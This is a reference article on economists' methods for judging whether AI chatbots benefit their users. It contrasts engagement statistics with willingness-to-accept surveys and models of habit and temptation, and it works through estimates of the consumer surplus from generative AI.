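# Do AI products benefit their users? Economists' welfare measures as a test

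## What it means for an AI product to benefit its user

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages written or spoken in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Sales and usage statistics are not enough to determine whether chatbots make their users better off. Welfare economists study how well off people are and have developed ways to value free goods, such as search engines and social media. They now apply the same methods to chatbots.

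An AI product's benefit to its users is hard to judge from its price, because most of them pay nothing. Someone who buys a loaf of bread for $4 shows that it was worth at least $4 to them, but someone who opens a free chatbot shows only that it seemed worth the effort of opening. By early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. Advertising helps to pay for the rest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* put the company's revenue from advertisements in ChatGPT at a yearly rate of $1 billion. But advertisers pay for what users' attention is worth to their own businesses, so this revenue doesn't measure what the chatbot is worth to users.

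People use chatbots mostly for everyday questions and for help with text. In mid-2025, about 29% of ChatGPT messages were for practical guidance, about 24% for writing and about 24% for finding information, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study written largely by OpenAI staff. It also found that 73% of messages had nothing to do with paid work. Guidance, writing and finding information were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which put images and other media at 7.8% of messages. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter did so daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. About four in ten adults used them to look for information, 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work, and one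 in ten used them for emotional support.

### What engagement figures record

Engagement is how much people use a product, and a company can measure it directly from its own servers. The most familiar measure is the number of active users per day, week or month. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines a weekly active user as anyone who has sent a message in the past seven days, so someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who types for forty hours. The result is closer to a count of accounts and browsers than of people. Chatterji and colleagues note that someone can be counted twice if they have two email addresses or use the product on two devices without logging in.

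Minutes of use measure how much of a person's day a product takes up. Social media companies long boasted about them, and *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) cites an average of 50 minutes a day on Facebook and its sister platforms. Minutes are harder to interpret for a chatbot, because many people use one to save time, and a faster answer means fewer minutes.

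Message counts have a similar weakness. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each. The message count goes up when a user finds a new purpose for the product, but also when the first answer was wrong and the user has to ask again.

Retention is the share of users who are still active some time after signing up, and companies often also track whether those users become more or less active. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start, in a sample that excluded anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. The company presented its growth figures as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". Chatterji and colleagues, who saw the same upward trend in earlier data, attributed it to better models and to users slowly discovering what the models can do.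 Either would be a benefit, so OpenAI may be right, but messages would also increase if people were forming a habit.

Ratings come closer to measuring benefit. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, which record the momentary opinion of users who click them. To cover the rest, the OpenAI study had a language model read the user's next message and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, a category that includes chitchat and talk about relationships, but only 2.7 for technical help. Some of that difference may arise because users notice broken code more easily than poor advice about a friend. The method also requires a next message, so it can't rate an exchange if the user gets a complete answer and closes the window.

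Sorting messages by topic does not show what they were for, either. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared chat logs with a national survey of American workers. Classifiers had assigned more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations to the work task of editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers have jobs whose official task list includes it. In most occupations, editing is a step towards something else, such as a legal draft or a research report, and the log rarely shows which, and even more rarely whether the draft was any good.

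### What a free product is worth in money

Economists begin with consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its user in money, minus what the user pays for it. They can measure that worth by willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get the good, or by willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up the good if they already had it.

Take an invented user, Maya, who is training to be an accountant and uses a free chatbot. She would pay at most $12 a month for it. Measured by her WTP, her surplus is $12 a month while the product is free. If the maker began to charge $8, she would stay and her surplus would fall to $4; at $15 she would leave. Now suppose that someone offers to pay her to go without chatbots for a month, and that she would refuse anything below $30. Measured by her WTA, the surplus is $30. If she were paying the $8 fee,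 she would save it by giving the product up, so she would settle for $22. This is why, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, a WTA figure is already net of the price and needs no further subtraction. (The laboratory's own estimate, which multiplies such answers by the number of American users, came to $183 billion a year in July 2026.)

The amount depends on exactly what the user would lose. Maya's $30 is for giving up every chatbot. She might accept $3 to give up one brand, since she could easily switch to a rival, and for simple facts she could go back to a search engine. Surplus is always measured relative to the next best alternative, so any one company's product can have a small value even when chatbots as a group have a large one.

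Maya has two valuations, $12 and $30, and a researcher has to choose between them. For free digital goods, researchers usually choose WTA because it matches the user's situation. Maya already has the chatbot, and the change being valued is its loss. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for asking chatbot users what they would accept. Corrigan and colleagues had reasoned the same way about Facebook, since asking people to bid for access they already have for free is somewhat artificial.

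In the simplest economic theory, the choice would hardly matter, because the two amounts should be nearly equal for a small purchase. In practice, WTA is usually higher, often about twice as high in experiments with mugs and lottery tickets. One reason is that a person's income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Another is that people tend to value a thing more once they own it, which behavioural economists call the endowment effect. They commonly explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain.

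For free online services the gap is far wider than two to one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked a national sample of Americans about nine social media platforms. Among current Facebook users, the median WTP was $5 a month and the median WTA was $99. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) doubts both numbers. Some people who offer little or nothing are probably protesting at the idea of a fee for something that has always been free. The $99 could be too high because a question about being paid, unlike one about paying, may not remind people of what else they could buy. Sunstein also suggests that some platforms are "wasting time goods", which people use for hours but consider worth little on reflection. If so, the $5 is the more accurate figure for those users. Any estimate for chatbots has to be read with this in mind, since the wording of the question can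 change a valuation by a factor of twenty.

### Three standards of benefit

Choosing a measure means taking a side in a disagreement about what benefit is. By one standard, people benefit when they get what they choose. Consumer surplus fits this standard because users' own trade-offs determine what a product is worth. By a second, people benefit when they feel better, and the evidence is subjective well-being, meaning their own reports of mood, life satisfaction or loneliness. By a third, people benefit when their lives go better in ways an outsider could check, such as health, skill or free time. Philosophers have long debated closely related views, known respectively as desire theories, hedonism and objective-list theories of well-being.

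A week of Maya's shows how they can part company.

| What Maya does with the chatbot | Minutes | Choice | Feeling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether two medicines clash | 1 | Glad she asked | No change | Avoids a bad reaction |
| Has it write two coursework exercises | 80 | Would do it again | Relieved | Hands the work in, learns little |
| Practises for an exam with it as tutor | 60 | Would do it again | Frustrated | Learns the material |
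| Talks to it in bed, seven nights | 420 | Keeps choosing it, wishes she did it half as much | Less lonely while talking, tired next day | Loses sleep |

Judged by choice, the week went well, since she used the chatbot voluntarily and would have turned down $5 to stay off chatbots until Sunday. The exception is the late-night talking in bed, where what she does differs from what she wishes she did, a conflict that economists treat with models of temptation and habit. Judged by feeling, the tutoring was the low point of the week and the coursework was a success, while the late nights would seem good to her at midnight and bad at breakfast. Judged by outcomes, the tutoring and the question about medicines were her best uses of the product. The coursework and the late nights were the worst, and the late nights made up three quarters of the minutes in the company's log.

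Each standard is open to a serious objection. People make choices they regret, and they choose without knowing what a product will do to them. Good feelings can come from flattery or a mistake, and people willingly give up some comfort for things they care about. Someone has to write the list of good outcomes, and it is not obvious why Maya should defer to that person about how much her sleep matters compared with having company at night.

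The conflict also arises with real users. Sunstein discusses an experiment in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who left became happier and less anxious, but knew less about politics than those who stayed. They still wanted a median of about $86 to stay away for another month, compared with $100 before they began. So Facebook was good for its users by the standard of choice and on the one outcome of political knowledge, but bad by the standard of feeling. They may have been right to want the money, because news and contact with friends are worth a little sadness. Or they may simply have started from the figure they gave a month earlier and lowered it, in which case the $86 means very little. Sunstein raises both possibilities and cannot choose between them on the evidence.

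Americans report practical gains from chatbots but hardly any improvement in mood. Three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help their productivity, and a similar share said that chatbots keep them informed; 5% reported harm in each respect. On happiness and relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. These are people's own judgements of their outcomes, though, and Maya, who handed in two exercises and learned nothing, could sincerely call herself more productive.

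### Four cases that a test must tell apart

Under any standard, a benefit is the difference between how the user fares with the product and how the same user would have fared without it. Use and benefit in this sense can combine in four ways.

- Much use and real benefit: a student works through a course with a chatbot as tutor, an hour a day for a term, and passes an exam that she would otherwise have failed.
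- Much use and little benefit: a man spends his evenings in conversations that he would rather have cut short, or a clerk coaxes a report out of the chatbot over forty messages and could have written it herself in the same time.
- Little use and large benefit: Maya's question about her medicines, which took one minute.
- Little use and little benefit: someone tries the product twice, gets answers that a search engine would have given, and forgets about it.

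Engagement figures rank the student and the clerk together at the top, and Maya's question at the bottom with the man who forgot. A measure of benefit has to distinguish the student from the clerk. It also has to capture the value of Maya's one-minute question, which is harder because such moments are rare and leave almost nothing in a log. It should allow negative values, since the evening conversations may leave the man worse off than if he had never started them. It should also move in the right direction when the product changes. If a better model gives the clerk her report at the first request, she sends thirty-nine fewer messages and has her afternoon free, so measured benefit should rise even though engagement falls.

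## Theory: when a person's choices show benefit and when they do not

An economist who treats Maya's WTA of $30 a month as her benefit from chatbots is relying on revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what is good for them. For the conclusion to hold, Maya must know the chatbot's good and bad effects on her. She must choose consistently over time, wanting the same things for herself at midnight as she did at noon. She must also bear all the harm from her use herself, which she does not if her classmates feel pushed into using a chatbot because she has one. When all three conditions hold, her WTA equals her benefit. Either of the first two can fail even for someone whose use affects nobody else.

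### Knowing the effects

WTA depends on what users believe. Suppose Maya correctly thinks the chatbot saves her time worth $30 a month. It also leaves her knowing less accounting, a loss she would value at $20 a month if she noticed it. Her WTA is $30 a month, but her benefit is $10. She could also underestimate the benefit, for example by forgetting the medical mistake the chatbot helped her avoid, and then her WTA would be too low.

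Habit-forming products complicate matters further because using them changes the person whose choices we are trying to interpret. The standard economic account is Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, what a person gets out of a good depends on how much they consume now and on a stock of past consumption, called consumption capital. Each use adds to the stock, which shrinks over time. A good is addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. Some addictions, such as jogging or religion, are beneficial because the accumulated stock makes life better. In a harmful addiction, the stock makes life worse, and the same amount of the good gives less satisfaction than it used to.

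The immediate loss from stopping grows as the addiction gets stronger, so WTA can differ from benefit. For an invented user, a month is worth $100 before he adopts an AI tool. Once he has the habit, a month with the tool is worth $98, and a month just after losing it is worth $90. He would ask for $8 to give it up for a month, yet he is $2 a month worse off than before he adopted it. WTA measures the loss from removing the tool now, not the gain from having adopted it. Another user, whose months went from $100 to $108 with the tool and would go straight back to $100 without it, would also ask for $8, so WTA alone cannot distinguish the user who gained from the one who lost.

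The length of the break also matters. Suppose half of the first user's habit wears off each month. Without the tool, his first four months would be worth 90, 95, 97.5 and 98.75, so by the fourth month he would be better off than with the tool, when a month is worth 98. By the tenth month he would have recovered everything he lost in the first three, and over a full year he would gain about 4. So he should demand 8 to stop for a month, but if he could foresee how the habit would fade, he would be willing to pay about 4 to be kept away for a year.

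Becker and Murphy would ask why such a person hasn't quit already. In their theory, people plan ahead and accept a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, as smokers do when they stop overnight. Someone who carries on must care little about the coming year or expect the habit to fade more slowly. The fall from 100 to 98 also doesn't prove that adoption was a mistake. The first months with the tool may have been worth 105, and he may have knowingly accepted the later decline in return. He has lost overall only if he mispredicted the tool's effect on him.

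*Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a study of cigarette taxes, states that if people do foresee all this, governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to others. The study calls the earlier evidence for forward-looking addicts fragile, but in its own test, smokers cut down after states had passed tax increases and before the price rose. That is good evidence that smokers give some thought to the future, but much weaker evidence that they weigh it correctly, since a person can plan for a tax and still smoke more than she meant to.

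### Choosing consistently over time

Temptation can lead people to choose things that don't benefit them, even when they know exactly what a product does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without much worry, because salad is less tempting.

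In their model of online platforms, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at a stream of items such as posts or videos. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to her, she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the platform, taking into account how the impulsive self will behave.

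The mathematics is short. Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested, and *W* the value of what she could otherwise do with the time. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and she gains *v* − *W* on each. After that she would like to leave. But each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, so she stays for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average and loses *W* on each. Therefore:

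- Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Welfare of the reflective self = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Greater moreishness and longer-lasting interest both make the session longer, but moreishness makes the user worse off, while lasting interest makes her better off. The table shows these effects for *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
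| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

A well-meaning platform that sees only session length might treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. If it doubles her session from five items to ten, it may have doubled her welfare or halved it, and the usage data would look the same either way. If moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, maximising use leads it to the bottom row. As long as she gains anything from a visit, slightly more moreish content will hold her longer without driving her away, so the platform stops only when her gain is zero. If it goes any further, she quits. An outside observer would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

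More use can be good for users even when content is moreish, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable too. Welfare can then rise along with use for a while before it starts to fall. Use can also be a misleading measure of welfare when there is no temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The clerk who needed forty messages to get her report is in a similar position. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising use comes close to maximising welfare. A platform therefore has to find out which kind of content it has before it can infer welfare from use.

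One way to detect moreishness is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. In the third row she wanted five items but viewed ten, and the extra five are a sign of moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against just minimising this regretted time, because a user who never opens the platform has none. A company could also compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction first rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

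Their model implies that WTA can distinguish two products that look identical in minutes of use. If a researcher asks the user before a session what she would accept to skip it, her reflective self would ask for 20 in the second row and 5 in the third. This works only if she foresees her own behaviour. If she wrongly expects to leave the moreish session after five items, she will ask for 10, twice what the session is worth to her. The timing of the question also matters, because a user in the middle of a session may answer from the urge to see one more item, whether or not she would enjoy it.

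### Measuring temptation

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured temptation with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. The economists studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

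To detect habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three after that. Participants had predicted this persistence quite accurately. They had also known about the bonus three weeks before it began, so a planner of the kind Becker and Murphy describe would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants' early response was only about 12% of what the theory predicts for people who fully take habit into account. They seem to have understood the habit but largely ignored it when deciding how much to use the apps.

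To test for temptation, the economists gave a separately randomised group the option of setting daily time limits for each app. A limit took effect the next day, and most participants could not override it on the spot. Someone who chooses consistently has no use for such a limit, because she can stop when she has had enough. Yet 89% set limits tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had them in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day. When Allcott and colleagues offered real money to switch the feature off, participants valued three weeks of access at $4.20 on average.

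Comparing the two treatments puts a dollar value on temptation. Losing $2.50 of a bonus for each hour of use reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The limits reduced it by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If use falls in proportion to the charge, a charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect as the limits. So temptation increases use as much as a subsidy of $1.09 an hour would. Habit adds to this effect, because using the apps more today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues' model implies that without self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps for 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction.

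The 31% is less certain than the 22 minutes, which the experiment measured directly. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. The participants had answered an advertisement during a pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits. Before the study, only about 5% of them had used any app to limit their phone use. The test itself is also open to question, because Carrera and colleagues had found that people sometimes take up commitments out of confusion or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that their participants kept the limits for weeks and that those who wanted limits most also reported the most trouble controlling their use. A lack of demand for limits would be harder to interpret, because people who are unaware of their temptation see no need for limits. Participants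 did underestimate their future use by about six minutes a day, which in the model means they underestimated temptation by a quarter.

Economists use the term internality for harm that people do to their future selves and ignore when choosing. Here it was small, an estimated $4.62 per person over three weeks, because much of the time lost to temptation was worth nearly as much as whatever it displaced. That estimate is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep their limits. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) scaled the loss up to $20.3 billion a year for all American social media users and compared it with estimates of consumer surplus that run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. If those figures are roughly right, people can overuse a product by a third and still be much better off with it than without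 it. The brief also reports wide differences between people, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

These figures describe social media in 2020, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for chatbots. Few people have trouble resisting the urge to draft cover letters with a chatbot, but the late-night conversations of someone like Maya look more like the behaviour that Allcott and colleagues measured. An average over all chatbot use could hide such conversations.

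### Deciding which choices count

All of these calculations measure welfare by the reflective self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they treat these preferences as the user's real ones, and the $20.3 billion is a loss only compared with what people would have chosen in advance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to build a theory of welfare that favors one self over another as little as possible.

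They begin with the cautious rule that one option is better for a person than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options. Suppose at noon Maya would choose to stop talking to the chatbot at eleven that night, but at eleven she chooses to go on until midnight. By this rule, neither evening is better for her. The rule never overrides her choices, but it can leave many options unranked.

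To decide more cases, Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people make under identifiable mistakes. They count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options and chooses differently when she understands them. Their example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping out does not show that the visitor wanted to be hit. Evidence of a mistake can come from psychology, brain research or a simple test of what the person knew. If Maya believes that the coursework she hands in is teaching her accounting, and a test shows that she has learned nothing, an economist could disregard her $30 figure and ask her again once she has seen the result.

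One objection is that someone must decide which choices are mistakes. That is easy in the visitor's case but not in cases of temptation, because at eleven o'clock Maya knows that she will be tired tomorrow. Bernheim and Rangel argue that in drug addiction, cues such as the sight of the drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made away from the cues are the better guide. Whether anything similar happens with a chatbot is an empirical question, and a critic could reasonably demand brain or behavioural evidence before disregarding half of someone's choices.

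Asking Maya which of her choices she stands by doesn't settle the conflict either, because her answer depends on when she is asked. At noon, she will endorse what she prefers at noon. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one choice made at a distance in time cannot validate another. Counting her choices doesn't help, since there is no neutral way to decide what to count. They concede that patterns of choice alone cannot resolve the conflict.

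There is also a serious case for trusting the choice made in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel note that people may judge their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete. At noon, surrounded by classmates, Maya may have forgotten what it is like to be lonely at eleven. Becker and Murphy similarly doubt smokers who say they want to quit but can't. They compare these smokers to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and argue that both will act once the benefits clearly exceed the costs of changing.

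Users often know better than outsiders what is good for them. A company can see from its log that Maya talked for seven hours in a week, but not whether she had anyone else to talk to or how badly she would have slept anyway. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants were content with how much they used their phones, and a limit imposed on everyone would have needlessly cut their use.

This defence is much stronger for questions about what people value than for questions about how a product affects them. Maya is the best judge of how much company at night matters to her compared with sleep. She is poorly placed to judge how much sleep she loses to the chatbot, or how much accounting she would have learned without it, because she can't observe what would have happened if she hadn't used it. A researcher who has compared users with similar non-users may well know more than she does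 about these effects, but less about what they are worth to her. This is a reason to inform people about the effects before asking for their WTA, but little reason to overrule their answers afterwards.

Information won't help with temptation, because both of Maya's selves may already have the facts. The 2026 brief describes a compromise from the phone experiment, in which some participants who reached their limit could extend it, but only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait lets people decide more calmly, and anyone who still wants to continue can.

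## Surveys that ask what people would accept to give up chatbots

The simplest way to find someone's WTA is to name a sum and ask whether they would take it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked this of about 3,400 American users of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. In March 2026 the average user would have needed $124.50 to go without it for a month. Across the country this comes to $172 billion a year, about twelve times estimated worldwide consumer spending on such tools in 2025. Yet half of the users would have given it up for a month for $11.48 or less. The gap between the average and the median comes partly from real differences among users and partly from how the researchers converted answers into dollars.

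### From yes-or-no answers to dollars

Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After dropping careless responses, they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Quotas kept both samples close to the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. The survey ended after the second question for anyone who had never used generative AI, but having used it once or twice was enough to continue. The list of products included an invented chatbot to catch false answers, and nobody claimed to use it.

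The central question was whether the person would "give up access to all AI tools" for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a stated sum. It listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples. Each person saw only one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, so in 2026 about 270 people answered at each amount.

A single answer reveals little about a person's WTA, so researchers have to infer values from the pattern of answers across many people. Maya, whose WTA is $30, would refuse $20 and accept $50, but neither answer shows that her WTA is exactly $30. *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* (Hanemann and Kanninen 1996) compares this to a dose-response study, in which each subject gets one dose of a substance and the experimenter sees only whether the subject lives or dies. The offer corresponds to the dose, and the yes or no to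 the outcome. Testing enough subjects at enough doses shows how susceptibility varies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit, a standard S-shaped curve, to the chance that a person accepts the offer. The curve uses the logarithm of the offer, so going from $10 to $20 moves a person as far along it as going from $100 to $200. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, are estimated from the answers, and *β*, the slope, measures how quickly acceptance rises as the offer increases.

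- Share accepting an offer of *p* dollars = 1/(1 + exp(−(*α* + *β* ln *p*)))
- Median WTA = exp(−*α*/*β*), the offer that half of users would accept
- Mean WTA = the area under the curve of refusals, from $0 to $500
- Yearly consumer surplus = mean WTA × number of users × 12

The third line gives the average WTA by adding up the share of people who refuse each whole-dollar offer. This works because the number of offers a person refuses equals their WTA in dollars. Maya, whose WTA is $30, refuses the thirty offers from $0 to $29. The researchers stopped adding at $500, their highest offer, so they counted anyone who would refuse $500 as wanting exactly $500.

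The number of users comes from a different survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, tracks the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied that share by the number of people in the age group. The total is too low because it leaves out users over 64, who also answered the valuation question.

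### The estimates from 2024 to 2026

| Period | Mean WTA per month | Median WTA per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | not given | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published the estimate in the top row before the others appeared, in the *Wall Street Journal*. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes their arithmetic. In the slides *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis compares the $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI in the same year and concludes that users received about 93% of the gains.

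The 2024 and 2025 totals use the same average of $98, so the increase between them comes entirely from a larger count of users. Valuations had probably risen too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also surveyed 502 people in December 2024 and found a median valuation of $0.52, which makes $98 look high for that year.

The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in a table and $3.40 in the abstract, but twice as $2.27 in the text. Its claim that the median rose about fivefold in under a year relies on the $2.27 figure. Starting from $3.39, the median rose a little more than threefold.

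The growth in the total also depends on whether the valuations and user shares come from the same period. The published total for 2025 combined valuations from July with a 48% share of users, which Bick and colleagues had measured in the first quarter. By the third quarter, the share was 54.5%. By this reference's calculation, matching each valuation to the share from its own quarter changes the totals to about $132 billion and $178 billion, an increase of 35% rather than the published 48%.

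In a later update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus for July 2026 at $183 billion a year, 58% above July 2025. Between March and July 2026, all the growth came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. If they used the latest share from Bick and colleagues, 61.8%, the new average valuation is about $120.

A different count of users would change the result more than that. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports a survey by Edison Research at SSRS that found 175.5 million weekly users in May 2026, or 65% of adults, up from 52% three months earlier. At $120 a month each, their benefit would be worth about $253 billion a year. But a broader count presumably includes more people who hardly care about the product, so multiplying it by the average from another survey would overstate the benefit.

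### What the average rests on

The paper does not report the slope, but the median and the mean together determine it. The share of users who refuse an offer of *p* dollars is 1/(1 + (*p*/*m*)^*β*), where *m* is the median and *β* is the slope. With a median of $11.48, the area under this curve up to $500 matches the mean of $124.50 if *β* is about 0.41. This and the figures that follow are this reference's own calculations. A slope of 0.41 implies that multiplying the offer by 2.7 raises acceptance by 8.5 percentage points, close to the 8.7 points in the paper's regressions.

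With a slope as shallow as 0.41, doubling the offer reduces the odds of a refusal by only a quarter. Extrapolated beyond the data, the curve implies that about 6% of users would turn down $10,000 for one month without chatbots. The average WTA is the area under this curve, which is finite only when the slope is greater than 1. Here the average would be infinite without a cap, so the choice of cap determines the estimate.

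| Cap per month | Mean WTA | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
| $500 | $125 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |

The same set of answers supports any of these totals. The first two rows lie within the range of the offers, but the last is an extrapolation, because actually offering $1,000 would produce new answers that might change the shape of the curve.

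According to the fitted curve, 17.5% of users would refuse $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute $88 of the $124.50 mean, or 70% of the national total. The curve overstates their number, because only 12% of those offered $500 refused it (about 33 of roughly 270 people). If refusals fell in a straight line from the fitted 24% at $200 to the observed 12% at $500, the mean would be $118 and the total $163 billion. The poor fit therefore affects the estimate, but much less than the cap does.

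Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their cap as conservative, since anyone who would refuse $500 may want far more. Ready and Hu (1995), in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, support the general point that cutting off the range gives a lower bound on the true mean. They also warn that a curve with too many people at the high end overstates the mean. The chatbot estimate has both features, so the cap lowers it while the excess of people at the high end raises it. Calling the cap conservative also assumes that the people who said they would refuse $500 would actually do so.

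Economists who use surveys to value nature have faced this problem for decades. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware whether they would vote for a programme to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird, if it meant a one-time tax. The tax ranged from $25 to $10,000. At $10,000, 23% still voted yes, although only 12% of people had already heard of the bird. Mean willingness to pay was $102 per household if the researchers ignored amounts above $200, and $2,254 if they used all of them. The median was $89 in both cases.

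Parsons and Myers take such persistent tails as a sign that people aren't treating the question as a real trade. Their respondents could show support for birds by saying yes to any price, whereas in the chatbot survey the high valuations come from people who say no. Someone who says yes out of habit or politeness therefore makes chatbots look less valuable, while someone who says no because they dislike the idea of being paid to give something up makes them look more valuable. A refusal of $500 is also easier to believe than a vote to pay $10,000 for an unfamiliar bird, since a freelance programmer who would miss a deadline without AI could sensibly refuse that amount. The survey doesn't show how many of the 33 were in that position.

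The median doesn't depend on the cap, but calculating a total requires the mean, since a few people who gain a great deal can outweigh many who gain almost nothing. If every user had the median valuation, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year, close to the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use as an upper limit for American consumer spending. Their conclusion that users receive most of the value from these products holds under any cap in the table, but it would be wrong if most of the refusals at $200 and above were insincere.

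The cap may also account for some of the growth. Collis's slides describe the survey behind the $98 differently from the paper. They date it to the end of 2024, with 2,000 respondents and offers of $1, $3, $7, $20, $55, $150 and $400. The shares who preferred to keep AI at those amounts were 55.9%, 50.6%, 46.5%, 42.1%, 28.4%, 27.5% and 12.2%. Joining these points with straight lines and stopping at $400 gives an average of $98. Half would accept about $3.50, which is close to the paper's median for July 2025. So the slides and the paper may well describe the same survey, with the date or the offers wrong in one of them.

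If so, the $98 average uses a cap of $400 and the $124.50 average uses a cap of $500. With a $400 cap on both, the average rose from $98 to $106, or about 8%, not the 27% the paper reports. Chance differences in who answered could move each average by roughly $12 either way, based on the number of people per offer. A rise of $26.50 is too large to be due to chance, but a rise of $8 could be, and so could the drop of a few dollars between March and July 2026.

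The rise in the median is more reliable, because the cap doesn't affect it. In the survey on Collis's slides, 44% of users would have given up AI for a dollar. On the fitted curve for March 2026, that share is 27%. The share refusing large offers changed little, with 12% refusing $400 in one survey and 12% refusing $500 in the other. Fewer users seem to regard chatbots as nearly worthless, but this adds little to a national total that depends on the users who value chatbots most.

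### Frequent users and what their answers mean

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that frequency of use was the strongest predictor of how much users valued AI. Regular users had a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users who were alike in the other respects the survey recorded. The median was $19.40 higher for Asian respondents than for white ones, $9.40 higher for men than for women, and $9.10 higher for people who used AI in their jobs. Older users valued it more, by about $6 for each standard deviation of age. Once the researchers took use into account, neither having a college degree nor living in a rural area made a detectable difference.

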